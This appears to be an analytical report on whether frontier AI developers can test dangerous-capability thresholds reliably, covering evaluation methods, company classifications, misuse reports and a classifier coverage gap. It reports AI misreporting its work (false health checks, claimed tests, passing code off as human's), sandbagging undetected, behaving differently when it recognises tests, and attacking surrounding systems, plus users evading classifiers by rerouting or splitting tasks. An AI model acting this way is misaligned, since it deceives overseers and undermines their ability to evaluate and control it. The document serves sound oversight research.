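The company also has to consider how common dangerous models are. Suppose 30% of models like this one are over the threshold, and the test misses a quarter of those and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. Out of 1,000 such models, the test would clear 75 of the 300 that are over the threshold and 630 of the 700 that are not. About 11% of the cleared models (75 of 705) would therefore be over the threshold.

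The share of cleared models that are over the threshold rises as models improve, even if the test stays the same. If 60% of new models were over the threshold, the share would be about 29% (150 / 510). A less sensitive test also raises it. With the original 30%, a test that missed half of the models over the threshold instead of a quarter would give a share of about 19% (150 / 780). Nobody knows these rates for a real test, but there is good evidence about what causes misses.

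### Weak elicitation and refusals

Different testers can get very different results from the same model. Anthropic reported that when three chemistry experts assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. A group of Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to word questions in a way that got useful answers. A company that relied on one unskilled tester could easily conclude that a capable model was harmless.

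The test software can also affect a model's score. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. These changes were small, but they reversed the two models' ranking.

A model's refusals can hide much of what it can do. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model scored zero on one free-response biology test because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts.

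Refusals can hide a capability, so developers run many weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. This removes most refusals but can introduce new errors. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also gave overoptimistic plans and guessed at figures, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. Poor technical calibration was one of Anthropic's reasons for concluding that the model could not replace scarce experts. If leaving out the refusal training caused some of that weakness, Anthropic may have mistaken a side effect of its test method for evidence that the model was safe.

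### Too little computing time

Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many an agent can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that these caps can hide a lot of ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

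Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap on tokens cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a fixed cap can hide more ability with each generation. Over the past year, the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

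AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold. An attempt at the higher limit costs only about $10 on average. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

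These results come mainly from hacking and software, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. More computing time helps less when a model gets little feedback. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Wallace and colleagues had a model answer biology questions many times and take the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise found diminishing returns and eventual plateaus. Tight computing budgets are therefore probably a bigger problem for tests of automated research than for written tests of weapons knowledge.

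Computational biology is an intermediate case, because an agent can check some of its predictions against data. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's weapons tests for Mythos 5.1, questioned the budget for the RNA design task. The model had one million tokens, worth about $50, and people had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that this gave people two to ten times the model's resources. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the novel-weapons threshold, but wanted Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger budget.

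### What changes after the test

Users can give a model tools that it lacked during testing. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier found that web browsing substantially raised scores on its biology tests. A company that tested a model without a browser could underestimate what the model can do with one.

Better supporting software can have the same effect. AISI's agents could make use of 50 million tokens partly because a tool let them keep track of more of their earlier work. AISI could not determine precisely how much of the gain came from this software and how much came from the models.

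Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen material, changes the model itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous an attacker could make it by fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to do better at biology while using a web browser.

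The retrained model improved on many biology tests, but it scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it led on that one by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. It still could not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had made training data specifically for that. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

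This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version alone, but it covers only what OpenAI could get the model to do in August 2025. Anyone who kept a copy of the weights can train it further with newer methods, and OpenAI cannot take the copies back. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the model for automated AI research. They considered it far below the High threshold in that area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to help much.

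Companies often begin testing before a model is finished. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated novel-weapons tests on the final version, but expert red-teaming and some of the known-weapons scores came from an earlier one. Wallace and colleagues also used a near-final version of gpt-oss. The difference between the tested and final versions is probably small if little training remains, and a company can check by running harmless science tests on both.

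Short testing periods make these problems harder to catch. In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for harmful behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. It published the model's system card six weeks later. A day is long enough for many automated tests, but not for a trial with people. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 warned that such expert assessments may become impractical as models improve faster. They also noted that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

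### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to near American levels in a few months.

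Researchers cannot measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often the model mentions it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests where Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer (72%) but said so more often (11%). Forkast reported that the share of samples in which OpenAI's models voiced this awareness fell from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been less aware or may just have mentioned it less.

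Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

Anthropic also checks a model's internal states for signs that it thinks it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed transcripts from an audit of the model's behaviour. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema points out, Anthropic does not estimate how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test, so readers cannot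 tell how far to adjust the results.

The effect of test awareness on behaviour varies. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of a test and less when researchers added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice called it tentative.

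OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

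These findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the test was measuring. A model may behave more honestly if the test appears to measure honesty, and may ignore a warning it would normally respect if the test appears to measure whether it finishes the job. In either case, a company that relies on the test will misjudge what the model does in real use.

Awareness of being tested does much less harm to tests of capability. Recognising that a virology question is part of a test doesn't teach a model any virology, so its score should be about the same if it is trying to do well. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, can deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. Anthropic found no case of Mythos 5.1 underperforming on purpose in its internal monitoring.

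Evaluation awareness is therefore a smaller problem for the weapons thresholds than for the automated research thresholds. For automated research, a company also relies on behavioural tests to judge whether a model would sabotage its work if it thought nobody was checking.

One way to improve these tests is to make them more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to predict how a new model would behave. The model then has fewer clues that it is being tested. But the method can only find problems in the kinds of conversation people already have, and an attempt at serious sabotage may be too rare to show up.

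### Safety buffers and repeated tests

A company can allow for capabilities its tests miss by acting well before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's original policy was meant to do this with a buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up in training. The company dropped the fixed figure when it revised the policy in October 2024, because it could not confidently predict which test results would leave that much margin. Rough forecasts of how much a model might improve before its next assessment are less precise, but they better reflect what the company knows.

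A buffer measured in effective training compute also leaves out improvements that come without more training. If effective training compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer covers about ten months of progress (log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). But AISI's estimate rose from 2 hours to 14 hours when it gave the models more tokens, without further training. A buffer based on test scores could cover both kinds of gain, but to cover a jump that large, the company might have to set its alert threshold so low that nearly every new model triggered it.

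Retesting a model after release can reveal improvements that nobody foresaw. A company can retest when a useful tool appears, when computing gets cheaper, or when it starts letting customers fine-tune the model. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is working on ways to check whether the score has stopped rising as the budget grows. This helps distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

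Retesting a model after release only limits how long a mistake about its capabilities lasts. If a company finds that a model it hosts is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the safeguards, but it cannot undo the help users have already received. If the model is open-weight, the company cannot reliably add safeguards to copies that other people hold. The staff who would retest a model may also be busy testing the next one.

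### The cost of false alarms

More cautious tests flag more models that are below the threshold. In the example with 1,000 models, the test flags 225 dangerous models and 70 others, so about 24% of its alarms are false. Suppose the company lowers the score at which a model is flagged, so that the test misses only 10% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. About 6% of the models it clears are then over the threshold (30 / 520), but about 44% of the models it flags are below it (210 / 480).

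Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. Closer monitoring has little effect on users, but blocking questions about biology can seriously hinder scientists' work.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the novel-weapons threshold but, as a precaution, still restricted access to its abilities in dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons. It had done the same with Mythos 5 in June. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the public version switched users to a weaker model in response to a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions.

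A classifier can block harmless questions even when the company has correctly judged the model dangerous. Suppose 10 out of a million biology questions are malicious, and a classifier blocks 9 of them along with 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless questions. The company may reasonably accept this if answering one of the nine could lead to mass casualties. But if the model could not have helped the malicious users anyway, the people who asked the harmless questions are refused answers with no gain in safety.

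Vetted access can reduce how much safeguards hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved people and organisations use its models with looser biology safeguards. The program probably works best for established laboratories, which can easily show who they are and what they do. A student or a researcher at a small institution may find it harder to qualify or may not think to apply.

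Restrictions can also hinder AI research. Fable 5's safeguards covered the development of frontier models as well as biology and hacking. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic first planned to alter some of the requests they covered without telling the user, but dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. He thought the restriction itself was legitimate but noted that it could also serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Hidden changes would have been especially harmful to researchers, because they could not have known whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the safeguards had limited the model's help.

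## What developers decided, and what use after release showed

By spring 2025, Anthropic's tests could no longer show that its strongest model was well below the weapons threshold, but no trial had shown that the model exceeded it. The company still had to choose which controls to release the model under. OpenAI and Google faced the same choice within weeks.

### Three precautionary decisions in 2025

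Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the predecessor of today's known-weapons threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, partly because people using the model had done so much better in its planning trial. Anthropic applied the safeguards that its policy reserved for models that had crossed the threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that Opus 4 was one of them. The main deployment control was a set of classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related questions. ASL-3 also tightened security around the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, kept the older safeguards.

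OpenAI had prepared for a similar decision in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology for a second model to judge.

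Two weeks later Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer before answering. Google judged that the model's knowledge of some CBRN scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold, but did not find that the model had reached the critical capability level. Google added safeguards and kept testing.

The three companies faced much the same uncertainty about whether their models had crossed a threshold, but only Google had a label for this situation. Anthropic and OpenAI had to act as though their models had crossed one while saying they did not know. The AI news site gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements bias decisions towards "not crossed" unless there are intermediate warning levels, which would lead developers to treat doubt as a reason for caution.

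If a company applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it needs good evidence to release a model without them. The drawback is that the classification soon stops distinguishing between models. Anthropic put Opus 4 and the far stronger Claude Mythos 5 in the same category for known weapons, though they were released more than a year apart.

### Claude Mythos 5

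Anthropic released this model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacked some of these and was initially available only to vetted organisations that protect critical software.

Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the known-weapons threshold (CB-1), though it said it was difficult to be fully confident. The model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic therefore kept its blocking classifiers, controlled who could be exempt from them, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and protected the weights against theft.

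Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2), but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic thought the model might replace them in a few areas, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

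That last finding would probably have been enough to put Mythos 5 over the threshold under the previous definition. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers. In May, a month before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the threshold to cover AI that could replace scarce experts. There is a reasonable argument for the new wording, but the finding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold depends on it.

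Anthropic added protections anyway. New classifiers on Fable 5 passed questions about advanced biology to a weaker Claude Opus model, and vetted scientists could apply to use Mythos 5 without that restriction. The decision fits what Mowshowitz wrote two months later, that he expects a leading company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it obviously poses the kind of risk the threshold was meant to capture.

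Despite this precaution, Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 instead of adopting the stronger security it recommends to the industry past this threshold. It said that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritising this.

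Anthropic's August 2026 risk report roughly estimated the risk from novel weapons. On Mowshowitz's account, it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker. Ten such attackers would produce Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Anthropic calls the risk low, but Mowshowitz thought several of the inputs were far too low and noted that even a 2% chance per decade of something worse than Covid-19 would make this a very important risk.

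### The latest classifications

Anthropic's language about known weapons has since become firmer. In Claude Opus 5's system card, the company said only that it "treated" the model as having crossed the known-weapons threshold. In September 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the capability, 16 months after first saying it could not rule out that a model had it.

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos.

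OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models High for biological and chemical weapons and Critical for cybersecurity. Only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

| Model | Known or existing weapons | Novel weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
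| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Crossing not ruled out | Next level ruled out | Not crossed |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Below Critical | Below High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | No separate threshold | Critical level not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, much less clearly than before | Not crossed |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
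| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Judged crossed | Not crossed, with some uncertainty | Risk assessed as low |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | Below Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High | Below Critical | Below High |

Google's findings on AI research have developed in the same way as Anthropic's. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels, including those for AI research.

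### How companies settled doubts about automated research

In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and it relied on a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, it was less confident in its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview than for any earlier model, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card. In August, Axios quoted it as saying that it was less confident than in its previous risk reports. Each time, Anthropic decided that its models were below the threshold. If it had treated automated research the way it treated known weapons, it might have applied the safeguards for that threshold by early 2026.

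Anthropic did have evidence for this. Mythos 5's system card lists mistakes the model made in real work at the company. In one case it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. In another it said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. It also tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. A company could not replace its researchers with a model that does these things unsupervised. But such a model could greatly speed up research if people caught most of the mistakes, so the examples are much stronger evidence about Anthropic's substitution condition than about its acceleration condition.

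Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were below the threshold because it had already found a more capable model to be below it. This saves work, but if the assessment of the stronger model is wrong, every model cleared this way may be misclassified too. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had to assess it directly.

Doubt has still led to some precautions. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risks from its models as of summer 2025, and shared the passages it removed from the public version with METR and an internal team of critics. Later that year it committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by any model stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, because it expected such models to be close to its research threshold. The company must explain in these reports why it thinks its models are safe to use internally, but the reports do not limit that use.

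Anthropic used classifiers in Fable 5 to limit other people's research on frontier language models. The classifiers covered a narrow set of work, such as building systems for large training runs and designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data.

OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at an automated-research threshold, which is the clearest exception to the pattern. But the rating added few requirements, because Astra's biology rating already required the same security standard and the same report on misalignment. A Critical rating for self-improvement, by contrast, would halt development.

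Companies' decisions seem to depend more on how burdensome the response would be than on whether the threshold concerns weapons or research. When unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, companies have been willing to add classifiers, vet users or write a report. They have been slower to protect the weights against states or restrict their own research. Anthropic's handling of the novel-weapons threshold fits this pattern, because it added classifiers to Fable 5 but left its security at the same level.

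There are also good reasons to treat the two kinds of threshold differently. A company can watch its own research speed up but may never see an attacker use its model. Anthropic's acceleration condition is also meant to be an early warning, so crossing it would not mean that a catastrophe was close. These reasons would be more convincing if outside reviewers agreed that the condition had not been met, but METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already met it. Days after METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company released Mythos 5.2. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) noted that this was its first release since the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) used the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the discussion of the research threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

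### Doubt about Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI responded to uncertainty much more forcefully in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It immediately restricted its own work on the model.

Over the next few weeks, further tests settled the question. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

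Nobody could run an equivalent test for weapons, because it would involve asking novices to make a weapon. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, and more than a year later it still described that rating as precautionary for GPT-6 Astra. A company may have to keep precautionary safeguards for biology in place for years without finding out whether the model is dangerous, while in cybersecurity it can find out within a few weeks.

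The Astra case also shows that a company can restrict its own work when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. After its two-week pause in training, OpenAI kept its large frontier run on hold until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. It also continued to hold back some smaller experiments. When it released the model, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

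OpenAI's evidence for its new safeguards was strong but did not show that they were complete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It complied with the rest, about one in 12, so other safeguards have to block those. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra did not try in any.

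Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported later in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Anthropic also rewrote its thresholds as its models approached them. Experience with a real case is a good reason to improve a rule, but these rewrites make it hard to predict from either company's current framework what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

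### What reports of misuse show

Companies can learn something from their own users about whether anyone tries to use a model for weapons, which neither tests nor classifications show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish evidence of this kind.

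The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

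In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

The other three cases involved work that the classifiers did not block. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. In the other two, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins for state-supported programmes whose stated aims were largely medical. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were scientists working on new compounds.

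Anthropic did not claim that any of these people meant harm. The same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist in a secret programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of staff thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further than Anthropic's account when it reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". WDBO described research that could have led to such weapons, which was closer to Anthropic's account.

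The cases are good evidence that people want this kind of help and will work hard to get around restrictions. They also show gaps in the controls. A ban did not keep the first operator out for long, and some users reached Claude through services that do not retain conversations, which makes misuse much harder to investigate. Blocking one model can also push users to another, which reduces risk only if the other model is weaker or better protected.

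They cannot show how much Claude helped, because there is no comparison group. If the poxvirus application would normally have taken three weeks to write, for a project lasting three years, Claude saved about 2% of the project's time (3 / 156 weeks). Claude might have contributed far more if its central hypothesis was better than the scientist's own, or nothing if the funder rejected the application. Anthropic could see the conversation but not what happened in the laboratory.

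Five chosen examples also cannot show how common such work is, but a broader search gives a better idea. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both good and harm. Anthropic could count only the users it recognised, and the most skilled ones may look like any other scientist.

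Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons include a little more information about results. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, partly because the group had split the work across sessions to hide its purpose.

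OpenAI and Google also publish reports on misuse, but these have mostly concerned hacking, fraud, influence campaigns and attempts to copy their models. Neither has reported biological cases like Anthropic's, but that is weak evidence that their models have been used this way less often. Anthropic's cases became known only after it investigated users and decided to publish what it found.

Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably separate good from harmful uses in advanced biology, and that companies should offer the strongest abilities only to vetted users. The last three cases support this fairly well, because the purpose of the work mattered more than the content of any question. Vetting would not stop a scientist at a credible institution who hides the purpose of their work, but the company would at least know whose account to investigate.

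### Classifiers that did not run

In the misuse cases, the classifiers mostly worked as Anthropic had designed them. But in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

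The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic, so flagged conversations never reached anyone who might have noticed the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that the known-weapons threshold concerns. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

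After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people were supposed to seek harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

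This is reassuring, but it depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered. The 30 random transcripts do not test that, because Sonnet 5 had flagged them too. Anthropic could have estimated how many Sonnet 5 missed by having experts read a sample of the unflagged conversations, though harmful ones might be so rare that even a large sample would contain none.

The company made a cautious decision about Opus 4, but for 11 months the main control that resulted did not cover 50,000 people. A model's classification reduces risk only if the resulting controls are applied, and a small gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but does not run on 5% of dangerous requests. About 6% get through (0.95 × 1% + 5%). Improving the classifier until it stops 99.9% lowers this only to about 5.1%.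 An attacker who knows about the gap can send every request where the classifier does not run.

Ordinary safeguard tests may not reveal this kind of failure. Testers usually try to trick a classifier into letting a dangerous request through, which shows how well it works when it is running. To find a gap in coverage, a company has to list every route to the model and check that the classifier runs on each one. It could check by regularly sending a harmless request that the classifier should always block through each route, and investigating any route that returns an answer.

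Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it did not know about. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right concern, and noted that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect many conversations.

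A second failure on the same platforms supports that concern. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic's own monitoring did not catch the problem. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, which limited the damage.

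### What open-weight models change

A company can correct mistakes like these when it runs the model itself, but not once it has released the weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards or run the model without classifiers. If a company cannot rule out that a model it plans to release with open weights has crossed a weapons threshold, it has to keep the weights private, weaken the model's dangerous abilities before release, or accept the risk.

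This is why OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 only after judging that even a version it had retrained itself was below the High threshold. For a hosted model, it could have treated an unclear result as High and added safeguards, as it did with ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier.

Open-weight models also make controls on other companies' models less effective. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report, who built software for suppressing air defences, used Claude alongside a model running on a private network. Anthropic could ban the developer's Claude account but had no control over the other model.

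Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, makes this harder to manage. Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had done this with Claude without permission since February 2026. Alibaba alone collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July and used Claude's reasoning to train several generations of its Qwen models. Anthropic also found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology even when the exchanges contain little biology. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the new model. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, so some of these abilities may end up in models that nobody can monitor.

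A threshold can be useful even if it mainly delays access. Suppose an open-weight model with the same abilities appears nine months after a company restricts its own. The restrictions then give governments and laboratories nine months to improve disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders. The delay is much less useful if nobody uses the time, or if the company spends most of it deciding whether its model has crossed the threshold.

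## Can the thresholds be tested reliably before deployment?

By late 2026, developers' tests could justify precautions but often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. How much this matters depends on how the result is used. A company can reasonably add a classifier on weak evidence, but it needs better evidence to stop development or persuade its rivals to stop.

The case for thresholds rests on four premises:

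- People can name dangerous capabilities before any model has them.
- Tests can detect those capabilities in time.
- Developers can have safeguards ready when a model needs them.
- Developers will act on the result.

### Naming the dangers in advance

This premise is strongest for weapons. Governments worried about biological and chemical attacks long before language models existed, so companies had a good idea of what kinds of help would matter.

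The main objection is that companies keep changing their lists of thresholds, so the lists probably leave something out. Anthropic first added a threshold for sabotage by its own models in its February 2026 revision. The same revision removed radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy did not explain why.

An incomplete list of thresholds can still be useful, because a weapons threshold protects against weapons misuse even if the next unexpected risk arises in another area. But a model below every listed threshold may still be unsafe.

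### Detecting them in time

Bad luck, weak elicitation and small computing budgets can all make a test miss a capability. Anthropic has described a different problem in biology, a "zone of ambiguity" in which the tests work but do not establish whether the risk is high or low. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them is not a strong argument that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either.

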